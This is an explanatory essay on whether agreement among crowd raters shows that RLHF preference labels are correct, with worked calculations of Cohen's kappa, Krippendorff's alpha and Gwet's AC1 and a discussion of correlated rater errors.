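# Does agreement among crowd raters show that preference labels for reward models are correct?

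## How preference labels are made, and what could make one correct

Developers train AI chat systems partly on people's judgements of quality. A person reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. This record is called a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of labels to train a reward model, a second program that gives any response a numerical score, and then adjusts the chat system so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some labels come from experts and others from crowd raters, whom developers recruit through an online platform or a labelling company without requiring expertise in the subject.

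Most of these comparisons have no answer key, so dataset builders give the same pair to several raters and measure agreement, or how often the raters choose the same response. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of published datasets, found that builders who computed agreement mostly did so after labelling was over, to demonstrate the quality of their data. Readers then take high agreement among raters who passed a screening test as proof that the labels are correct. Whether it is proof depends on how the labels are made and what a label could be right or wrong about.

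### One pair, from prompt to reward model

Few developers publish how they collect preference labels. The largest recent public sets of human preferences come from the chip maker NVIDIA, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA made one of these sets, which has about 40,000 pairs, in enough detail to follow a single pair through the process.

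The prompt comes from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two language models from a pool of 17 each write a response. Three to five raters independently score the pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and each writes a sentence or two of justification. Raters may search the web but may not use AI tools. They need a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience for code prompts. The requirements for general prompts are lower, so that part of the data comes closest to crowd rating.

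Next the builders merge the scores into a single consensus label for each pair. They throw out a pair if any rater called both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, they keep the three scores closest together. If those three differ by more than 2, they drop the pair. Otherwise they average the three scores and round the result. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2. The three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67, so the label becomes −2, meaning the first response is better. The label doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the second response.

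Wang and colleagues reported agreement of 0.89 on a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They credited this partly to recruitment and quality control and partly to the removal of outlying scores and contested pairs. Because the 0.89 was calculated after that removal, it fairly describes the finished dataset but is a poor guide to how often five strangers would have agreed on the original pairs.

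Asking raters to compare responses can work better than asking them to grade each one. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes two experiments by Henkel and Hills on grading schoolchildren's work. When raters chose the better of two short answers instead of putting each answer in a category, accuracy rose by 13% and Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose from 0.66 to 0.80. We would expect agreement and accuracy to rise together if agreement were a usable sign of accuracy, though it is fairly clear which of two such answers is better.

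The consensus label then goes to the reward model. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks the first response, r1 and r2 are the reward model's scores for the first and second responses to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when r1 is higher by 1, and 88% when r1 is higher by 2. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

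Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each recorded choice. If the preferred response already scores 2 points higher than the other, this penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13, and training raises its score and lowers the other. A wrong label affects the scores as strongly as a correct one would, because the calculation uses only the recorded choice and the two scores.

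A consensus label also discards the size of the majority, so a three-to-two pair trains the model in the same way as a five-to-nil pair. If all five raters' choices went into training and split three to two, the best-fitting lead for that pair taken alone would be 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 3/2), a weak preference. With a single consensus label, the penalty keeps shrinking as the lead grows, so no finite lead fits best.

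The formula gives each response a single score, which assumes that raters share one ordering. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those choices. It also cites a proof that, if raters fall into groups with different tastes, pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mix of tastes. The assumption of a shared ordering is still often close enough when responses clearly differ in quality.

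According to the textbook, the preferred response is often only better than the alternative, not correct in an absolute sense. The label "the first is better" can be correct even if both responses contain mistakes.

### The inference, laid out as premises

The argument from agreement to correctness goes like this:

1. The raters passed a screen.
2. Raters who passed the screen agree with one another.
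3. Therefore their consensus label is correct.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), a paper on reward models for text, images and other media, treats agreement among raters as a sign of label quality. The raters were a small group of PhD students, and the 15% of samples on which they could not reach consensus were dropped. The paper then reports an alpha of 0.701 as "substantial agreement" in its account of quality control.

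People rarely doubt that the screening in premise 1 took place, but what passing it shows is an open question. Passing an attention check, an item that anyone who reads it will answer correctly, shows that a rater was reading. Passing a gold question, an ordinary-looking item whose answer the researchers fixed in advance, shows that a rater can handle that item. Only experiments that compare screened raters with other raters can show whether the skill carries over to the real pairs.

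Agreement statistics are evidence only about premise 2. The conclusion also requires that the raters be right more often than wrong on the pairs in question, and that they not make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Researchers can test these requirements by comparing crowd labels with expert labels, by giving every rater the same misleading cue, or by having experts relabel a random sample without seeing the crowd's choices. Experiments that train reward models on flawed labels instead measure how much damage a wrong consensus does.

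Low agreement makes premise 2 false, so this argument no longer supports the labels. Low agreement doesn't show that the labels are wrong, though. Raters may disagree because some are careless or because the two responses are equally good.

### Reliability and validity

Inferring that labels are correct because raters agree conflates reliability with validity, which measurement theory treats as separate properties. A measurement is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

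*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a person's height to explain the difference between reliable and correct measurements. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus some error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. If a man who is 175 cm tall writes 180 on every form, his answers are perfectly reliable but 5 cm too high. Averaging a thousand of them would still give 180, because averaging cancels only the part of the error that varies.

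Preference labels can be unreliable or invalid. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. These scores are unreliable, and the rater probably had no preference to report. The paper's example of invalid labels is harder to detect because each rater is completely consistent. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If the developer meant emotionally supportive and every rater assumed informative, agreement would be high but the labels would measure the wrong quality.

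Reliability includes both agreement between raters and a rater's consistency over time, which can be surprisingly modest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". If each person had a stable preference and misreported it at random at a fixed rate, a 68% match would mean that they misreported about one choice in five. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is tiny and the model is crude (a second choice could also be "about the same"). Using several raters per pair can average out random errors of this sort.

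According to Ghafouri and colleagues, combining labels recovers a real signal when raters share an understanding of the quality in question, hold stable views about it and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions, but they worry about value-laden or vague questions. They also report that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so a basic screen does not remove it.

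### Four things a label could be right about

"Correct" needs a standard, and preference labelling has at least four candidates.

A *checkable fact* can decide between two responses when only one gets a sum right, or when the prompt sets a rule that a script can test. *Expert judgement* applies where there is no quick check but training helps, as with a treatment plan or the design of a program. A label can also be right because it matches the *rater's own considered preference*, meaning what the rater would still choose after careful reading, on another day and with the question worded differently. Or it can be right because it matches the *view of a defined population*, such as adult users in one country. In that case the truth is a proportion, and "60% prefer the first" may be the complete answer.

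The same votes prove different things under different standards. Take two invented pairs.

In the first, a user with a cold asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Response 1 is warm, well organised and confident. It gives the usual daily limit and adds that taking a cold-and-flu remedy as well is fine because it is a different medicine. Response 2 is curt, gives the same limit and warns that many cold remedies contain paracetamol and count towards it. The error in Response 1 is dangerous, and a lay reader can easily miss it. Five attentive crowd raters all choose Response 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

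In the second pair, the user wants a short poem about a goldfish. Both poems are competent, but only one rhymes, and all five raters choose it.

| Standard | Paracetamol: five votes for Response 1 | Goldfish: five votes for the rhyming poem |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | The consensus is wrong; a list of ingredients settles it | There is no fact to check |
| Expert judgement | A pharmacist would reverse the label | Poetry editors might side with the crowd or split |
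| Rater's own considered preference | Doubtful: a rater who learned of the error would probably switch | Each vote is right for the person who cast it, if it would survive a second reading |
| View of a defined population | Some evidence that lay readers find the answer appealing | Some evidence that most readers prefer rhyme, if the five are a fair sample |

Adding more lay raters would make the label for the paracetamol pair more misleading. If fifty more missed the error, the unanimous vote would grow from five to fifty-five, and the label would look better supported but be just as wrong. More raters do help with the goldfish pair, because the open question there is how many people prefer each poem. If a population were evenly split between the poems, five randomly chosen members would still agree unanimously one time in sixteen. A unanimous vote on a single pair is therefore weak evidence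 of a common taste, and a large dataset of evenly matched poems would contain many unanimous labels by chance.

The standard can also change within one prompt. The RLHF textbook also uses a goldfish poem as an example, but requires every sentence to start with the letter g. A rater can check whether a poem follows that rule, but choosing the better of two poems that do is a matter of taste. A rater who gives one overall verdict mixes the two questions.

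### Extension, evidence and authority

The choice of standard depends on why a developer should care what the raters think. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes three answers.

On the *extension* model, raters extend the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time to decide. A rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any label they dislike. Coyne places InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with preference labels, under this model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. When choosing raters, they counted it against candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In terms of the four standards, the defined population is the design team.

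On the *evidence* model, raters supply independent evidence about something the designers want to know. That may be a fact, such as whether an answer about medication dosage is right (one of Coyne's examples), or what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a phrase offensive.

On the *authority* model, raters have standing to decide. Their labels give the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, much as a legislature's vote binds people who think it mistaken. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has that standing. A group would have it only if it were random or representative and the designers agreed to be bound by the outcome.

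Coyne holds that agreement between raters is a suitable test of quality under the extension model, and under the evidence model as applied to facts, because agreement there suggests that the raters are tracking some real standard. It is not a suitable test for a community's preferences, since a faithful sample of a divided public should disagree.

Only under the authority model could consensus partly *constitute* correctness. If a properly chosen body votes that the chat system should refuse a certain request, then refusing is the right label because the body decided so, and there is no further fact that the vote could have missed. Consensus is not enough by itself, because the body must also be representative, its mandate must be real, and its verdict must be a reasonable reading of the question put to it. If these conditions are met, the vote settles the label, whatever the level of agreement.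 Under majority rule, a three-to-two vote is as binding as a five-to-nil vote, and Coyne advises against using agreement to validate labels of this kind.

Ordinary crowd labelling rarely meets those conditions. When a developer removes raters for disagreeing with the designers or with one another, the raters' judgments lose the independence that would have given them authority. Screening that makes sense for the paracetamol pair therefore undermines a claim that the labels represent the public's view on the goldfish pair. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions leave raters unsure whether to follow company policy, their own sense of harm or the community's, and that this may explain part of the low agreement in published work.

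### Labelling as measurement

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data, dated from 1972 to 2026, and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that labelling is a form of measurement and should go through the same stages as any other: define the concept, turn the definition into instructions, apply them to the items, then examine whether the results are reliable and valid. In their view, most teams check only agreement at the last stage. They call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity, because raters can share a misreading of a concept or follow ambiguous instructions in the same way.

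That is stronger than Coyne's position, which is that agreement about facts suggests convergence on something real. The two positions can be reconciled. Agreement makes a label more likely to be correct when raters are competent and err independently, but an agreement figure cannot show whether those conditions hold. Harvey and colleagues add that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to record a preference.

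They trace labelling problems to five sources:

- *Error*: the rater did not follow the instructions, through fatigue, haste or an attempt to game the task.
- *Ambiguity*: the instructions do not contain enough information to fix the label.
- *Impossibility*: the item itself does not contain enough information.
- *Subjectivity*: the label depends on the rater's own values, beliefs or assumptions.
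- *Identity*: the person, or the AI system, doing the labelling is not the kind of rater the task calls for.

Each source on the list needs its own remedy. Retraining a rater doesn't fix a vague instruction, and a better instruction doesn't help raters judge a pair that lacks the necessary facts. In the paracetamol pair, the five raters made no error in this sense, because they read carefully and did what they were told. An attention check would have missed the problem, which was one of identity if the task called for a pharmacist, or of ambiguity if nobody had told the raters to verify medical claims before choosing.

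To tell the sources apart, the study recommends letting raters mark an item as impossible to judge and having the same person label some items twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language processing reported the second practice.

Most of the interviewees who managed labelling projects calculated agreement and tried to raise it, though several of them also said that high agreement need not mean correct labels. They felt that outsiders would not accept their data without a good agreement figure, which suggests why the measure is still used. Interviews with ten researchers, all based in North America, cannot show how common that attitude is, and none of the projects in the study's summary of participants was described as preference labelling for a reward model.

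## How Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are calculated

The raw agreement rate between two raters is hard to interpret alone, because raters who never read the responses would also agree fairly often. Two raters tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs. If each picked the first response 90% of the time without reading, they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both correct for a baseline of chance agreement, and the choice of baseline explains most of their odd behaviour.

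### Kappa on 100 pairs

Suppose two raters, Nina and Omar, judge the same 100 pairs of responses, labelled A and B.

| | Omar chooses A | Omar chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Nina chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They choose the same response on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so the observed agreement, po, is 0.75. The expected agreement, pe, is how often they would match if each kept the same totals but chose without looking at the pair. Nina picks A 60% of the time and Omar 55%, so both would pick A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs. Both would pick B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Adding these gives pe = 0.51, and then:

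kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

The raters could have exceeded the baseline by at most 49 percentage points, and they exceeded it by 24, about half. Kappa is 0 when raters match only as often as the baseline and negative when they match less often.

The calculation doesn't use the correct answers. If both raters reversed every choice, the 45 and the 30 would swap places and kappa would still be 0.49.

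### Alpha on the same table, and with more raters

Alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Nina and Omar disagree on 25 of 100 pairs, so the observed disagreement is 0.25. To calculate the expected disagreement for alpha, we pool all 200 labels, 115 for A and 85 for B, regardless of who gave them. If we draw two labels from the pool at random, without putting the first one back, the chance that they differ is 2 × 115 × 85 / (200 × 199) = 0.491. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.491 = 0.49, the same as kappa to two decimals.

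Kappa and alpha diverge when one rater picks A more often than the other. Suppose all 25 disagreements went the same way, with Nina choosing A and Omar choosing B. Nina would then pick A 70 times and Omar 45 times. The expected agreement falls to 0.48 and kappa rises to 0.52, even though the raters match exactly as often as before and Nina now leans consistently towards A. Alpha stays at 0.49 because the pooled labels are still 115 As and 85 Bs. Most labelling projects treat raters as interchangeable, handing each pair to whoever is free, so alpha's baseline makes more sense for them.

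Cohen's kappa works only for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number because it compares every label on an item with every other label on that item (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). If five raters split three to two, 12 of the 20 ordered comparisons are mismatches, so the disagreement on that item is 60%. A four-to-one split gives 40%. The method weights each item by its number of labels, so that an item with five raters doesn't have far more influence than one with three. It excludes items with only one label because there is no other label to compare.

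Alpha can be calculated when some labels are missing, by leaving out any item with fewer than two labels. In Krippendorff's example, four observers sort 12 items into five categories and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. One item has only one label, so it is left out. The remaining 40 labels give an alpha of 0.743.

The figure of 0.743 treats the categories as mere names, so every mismatch counts equally. On a scale, however, labels of 1 and 2 disagree less than labels of 1 and 5. To reflect this, alpha can be calculated with each mismatch multiplied by the squared distance between the labels, in both the observed and the expected disagreement. The same 40 labels then give 0.849 if the steps are equal in size. They give 0.815 if only the order of the steps matters and the distance depends on how many labels lie between the two values. Both figures are higher than 0.743 because most of the observers'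 mismatches were between neighbouring categories.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used the ordered version of alpha because its annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale and did not all rate the same pairs. Alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When annotators re-rated a pair later with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The low alpha for meaning is therefore probably due more to consistent differences between annotators than to careless rating.

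Alpha measures the reliability of individual labels, but a panel's combined verdict can be more repeatable than any one member's. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI systems as judges, reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 and, by a related measure, a reliability of 0.802 for the panel's average grade. A developer who pays for enough raters can therefore get a fairly stable consensus label even when alpha is low.

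### When one label is rare

Now suppose that Nina and Omar both choose A on 90 pairs and disagree on the other ten, with each choosing A on five. They agree on 90% of pairs, but each picks A 95% of the time, so pe = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. Alpha is also −0.05.

This surprising result arises because two people who picked A at random 95% of the time would have matched just as often. Each rater chose B five times, and each time the other chose A, so the table gives no sign that they can recognise the pairs where B is better. Five B choices each is too little evidence to show that they can't.

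In *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable answers to them, all annotators agreed in 98.22% of cases on one labelling question, but alpha was only 0.13. On another question, they all agreed in only 71.59% of cases, yet alpha was higher, at 0.17.

Gwet (2008) argued in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that kappa miscalculates the baseline for chance agreement in such cases. His formulas show how much a skewed mix of labels affects kappa even when the raters' skill doesn't change. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, match on 82% of items whatever the mix of labels. Their kappa is 0.64 when labels A and B are correct equally often and 0.25 when A is correct 95% of the time.

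Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different pe. He assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses by tossing a coin, and that only guesses produce chance agreement. Coin tosses would push the labels towards an even split, so very uneven labels suggest little guessing. If p is the share of A labels, he estimates the probability that guessing is involved as 4p(1 − p), and half of those cases match by luck. In the skewed table p is 0.95:

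pe = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

In Gwet's simulations with 95% of items in one category, kappa was on average 32% to 60% below the true reliability, and AC1 was within about 2% of it. But the simulated raters followed his coin-toss model, which also defined the true reliability, and careless people on a labelling platform may behave differently. For example, two raters who click A every time without reading would get an AC1 of 1, while their kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

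The model also assumes that every rating that isn't a guess is correct. That may be reasonable for a clear-cut diagnosis, but it rules out the shared mistake in the paracetamol pair. Using a high AC1 to argue that preference labels are right therefore assumes much of the conclusion. For a table as lopsided as this one, the four counts are more informative than either coefficient.

Skewed labels don't always explain a low coefficient. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) attributed near-zero alphas on its single-choice questions largely to skewed labels. But alphas for two ordered ratings in the same study were only 0.12 and 0.20, so some of the disagreement was probably real.

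### Why preference labels are usually near balance

In a preference task, A and B normally refer to the positions of the responses on the screen. If the developer randomises the order, the better response is equally likely to be A or B, and attentive raters will choose each about half the time. When raters use both labels equally, pe is 0.50 and kappa and AC1 both equal 2po − 1, so the choice between them hardly matters.

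*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* includes both balanced and skewed answers. When annotators picked the better response, they agreed in 72.1% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.421. This implies an expected agreement of about 52%, so the choices were close to balanced. When annotators answered a yes-or-no question about completeness, they said yes only 11.8% of the time. For that question, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

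Randomising the order doesn't remove a rater's habit of favouring one side. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, individual annotators chose option A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. If two raters both chose A 70% of the time and agreed on 75% of pairs, kappa would be 0.40, compared with 0.50 for raters who favoured neither side. That drop is noticeable but much smaller than the one in the skewed table.

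How balanced the labels are also depends on what they name. Suppose the skewed table, with its kappa of −0.05, came from a test of a new model against an old one, with A standing for the new model. If the order on screen was random and we relabel the same choices as "left" and "right", we should get about 45 pairs where both raters chose left, 45 where both chose right, and five for each of the two ways they could disagree. Kappa would then be about 0.80.

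The figure based on position compares the raters' agreement on which response is better with that of people who can't tell the responses apart. The figure based on model names accounts for the new model's general lead and measures whether the raters agree about the exceptions. The position version is usually more relevant for reward model data, but any habit the raters share also raises it, so their kappa would be 1 if both always preferred the longer response.

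### Ties and finer scales

When raters can call a pair a tie, the analyst can count agreement in several defensible ways. Suppose Nina and Omar judge another 100 pairs, this time with a tie option.

| | Omar: A | Omar: tie | Omar: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina: A | 38 | 7 | 6 |
| Nina: tie | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Nina: B | 4 | 4 | 25 |

| Way of counting | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The answers must match exactly | 67% | 0.46 |
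| A tie is halfway between A and B, with squared distances | – | 0.62 |
| A tie is compatible with any answer | 90% | – |
| Pairs that either rater called a tie are dropped | 86% of 73 pairs | 0.72 |

Dropping ties raises kappa the most, because it removes 23 pairs on which one rater saw a difference and the other did not. As with NVIDIA's removal of contested pairs, the 0.72 applies only to the easier pairs that remain.

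A finer scale can raise or lower kappa. Suppose the raters in the first table, who made 75 matching choices and had a kappa of 0.49, had used a five-point scale from −2 (A is much better) to +2 (B is much better). Neither rater uses zero. On the 75 pairs where they choose the same response, they give the same grade 50 times and are one grade apart 25 times. On the 25 pairs where they choose opposite responses, both rate their choice "slightly better". Nina's totals from −2 to +2 are 23, 37, 0, 25 and 15, and Omar's are 22, 33, 0, 30 and 15.

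If only identical grades count as agreement, kappa falls to 0.31. If we weight disagreements by the squared distance between grades, which gives *weighted kappa*, it rises to 0.70, because the raters' grades are never far apart on the scale. All three values come from the same opinions about which response is better. The 0.89 that NVIDIA reported for its preference data is also a weighted kappa, so it should not be compared with an unweighted kappa from a two-way choice.

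Merging categories also changes the result. *SQuARe* gave annotators seven options for classifying questions, five of which were kinds of sensitive question. Treating those five as one category raised agreement to 63.62%.

### Scoring one response at a time or choosing between two

In Henkel and Hills's experiments on schoolwork, choosing between two answers worked better than grading each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared the two formats for AI responses, using 720 items from a public Anthropic preference dataset, half on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The 33 annotators were taking a graduate computer science course and had an hour of training. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

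Each item had two annotators, who judged it in both formats at different times. In the single format, they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the preference format, they chose A, B or neither and said how large the difference was. The researchers then derived a preference from each annotator's single-format scores by checking which response scored higher.

| | Derived from single scores | Chosen directly |
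|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one annotator saw no difference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Direct choice does slightly better on exact matches and slightly worse when ties count as compatible. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that neither format had a clear advantage. They also reported a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the raw single scores and 0.43 for the graded preferences. Those two values are for different scales, so the comparison in the table is fairer.

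*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found an advantage for pairwise choice. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.777 to 0.923 when it was based on pairwise choices, and at 0.714 to 0.870 when it was based on scores. The annotators used the scoring scale very differently. One gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Pairwise choice avoids this problem, as does subtracting one of an annotator's scores from the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev used subtraction, which may partly explain why their two formats gave similar results. The studies also measured different things, since a ranking built from many comparisons is less affected by disagreements about single pairs.

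The format changed which labels people gave. In the 720-item study, annotators' direct choices matched the preferences implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. The two formats also mostly produced strong disagreement on different items. With only two annotators per item, some of that mismatch must be noise, but it still suggests that a disputed pair is not necessarily inherently ambiguous.

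Dsouza and Kovatchev then removed the items on which annotators differed by three or more points, about a tenth of the data. Weighted kappa rose to 0.70 for single scores and 0.72 for preferences. They described the remaining data as high quality, but removing the largest disagreements guaranteed that kappa would rise, whether or not the remaining labels were more accurate.

### Where the thresholds come from

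Papers often describe a kappa value with a word such as "substantial". Most of these words come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977).

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch labeled ranges of kappa so that they could describe the strength of agreement consistently. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the records of 218 patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. Landis and Koch compared the neurologists' classifications with each other, but did not check either set against confirmed diagnoses.

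The stricter convention for alpha accepts data at 0.80 or above, allows tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and rejects anything lower. The 0.80 threshold goes back to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He observed that correlations between coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when coders' reliability was below that level. This is a reason to want less noise in data that will be used for such analysis, but it doesn't indicate what share of the labels is right.

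The same value can be interpreted differently under different conventions. *Omni-Reward* described its alpha of 0.701 as "substantial agreement", which matches Landis and Koch's table, but by the usual standard for alpha that value supports only tentative conclusions. The interpretation can also change with the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one set of psychiatric ratings had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" in Landis and Koch's table, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1 at all.

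Nobody derived these thresholds from the accuracy of labels, and no single cutoff could correspond to one level of accuracy, because kappa also depends on the number of labels. If two independent raters are each right 85% of the time and their errors fall evenly on the wrong labels, their kappa would be 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.66 with five.

For a balanced choice between two responses, an alpha or kappa of 0.667 requires raters to agree on about 83% of pairs, and 0.80 requires 90%. Agreement in ordinary preference data is often well below these levels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked how people read responses before choosing, found an alpha of 0.25. Its annotators matched the original dataset's labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement that the dataset's makers had reported. For a balanced choice, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

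## What agreement can and cannot imply about accuracy

Kappa and alpha are calculated without the correct answers, so inferring accuracy from them requires other information or assumptions. The agreement rate between two raters still puts some limits on their accuracy, as long as one response in each pair really is better.

### Limits that hold without assumptions

Suppose Nina and Omar agree on 73% of pairs. On each pair where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on those pairs is 50%. On each pair where they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If A is the agreement rate and c is the share of agreed pairs on which they are right, then:

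mean accuracy = A × c + (1 − A) / 2

The pairs on which Nina and Omar disagree contribute 0.27 / 2, or 13.5%, to their mean accuracy. If they are right on every agreed pair, their mean accuracy is 73% + 13.5% = 86.5%. If they are wrong on every agreed pair, it is 13.5%. Their 73% agreement rate is compatible with any mean accuracy between these two values.

The upper limit on mean accuracy is useful because every disagreement means that at least one rater made a mistake. A team that measures 73% agreement can't claim that its two raters average 90% accuracy, although one of them might be that accurate. For example, if Nina is right every time, Omar is right on 73% of pairs. The lower limit is not much use, and it falls as agreement rises, because raters who agree can both be wrong. At 90% agreement, mean accuracy can be anywhere from 5% to 95%, and at 100% agreement it can be anywhere from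 0% to 100%.

If a dataset builder discards the disputed pairs, the accuracy of the remaining labels is c, which the agreement rate doesn't restrict. To estimate c, the builder needs something other than the raters' labels, such as an expert's verdict on a random sample of the agreed pairs. If the expert upheld 85 out of 100, c would be about 0.85 and the raters' mean accuracy across all pairs about 76%.

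### Adding independent errors

We can get much more out of an agreement figure by assuming that:

- both raters are right with the same probability, p, on every pair
- their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely
- A and B are each the correct label half the time.

The raters then agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Expected agreement is 0.5 because the labels are balanced, so:

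kappa = 2 × (p² + (1 − p)²) − 1 = (2p − 1)²

If kappa is 0.6, then 2p − 1 is either 0.775 or −0.775, so p is either 0.89 or 0.11. Both values are possible because reversing every choice doesn't change kappa.

The labels alone do not rule out p = 0.11. We normally reject that value because people who understand the question are unlikely to be wrong on nine out of ten ordinary pairs, although a data file with the two responses swapped would produce the same error rate. A few pairs with known answers would show whether p is 0.11 or 0.89. Out of ten such pairs, a rater with p = 0.89 would get about nine right, and a rater with p = 0.11 would get about one right. The result applies only to pairs that resemble those ten, because the same rater could have p = 0.89 on most pairs and p = 0.11 on some other type.

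Under these assumptions, majority labels are more accurate than individual raters' labels. The majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.89, that is 0.97. With five raters, the probability rises to 0.99.

This is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) sets out its modern form. The theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that voters' chances of being right are independent once we fix which option that is, and that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 100,000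 voters is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

Dietrich and Spiekermann treat that number as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since large groups do get factual questions wrong. They think it reasonable to suppose that voters are right more often than not, but they reject the premise that votes are independent.

### A misleading cue on one pair in five

To see what happens without independence, suppose each rater is right with probability 0.9 on 80% of pairs. On the other 20%, a misleading cue, such as the confident tone of the wrong answer in the paracetamol pair, cuts that probability to 0.1. The raters judge each pair separately and never communicate. A and B are still correct equally often on both types of pair.

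Two raters agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on an ordinary pair and 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 on a misleading pair. Kappa is therefore 0.64, the same as if the raters were right 90% of the time on every pair.

| | Right 90% of the time on every pair | Misled on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Pairs on which three raters are unanimous | 73% | 73% |
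| Accuracy of one rater | 90% | 74% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 97.2% | 78.3% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 99.1% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy of a very large panel's majority | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy of unanimous verdicts by three raters | 99.9% | 79.9% |

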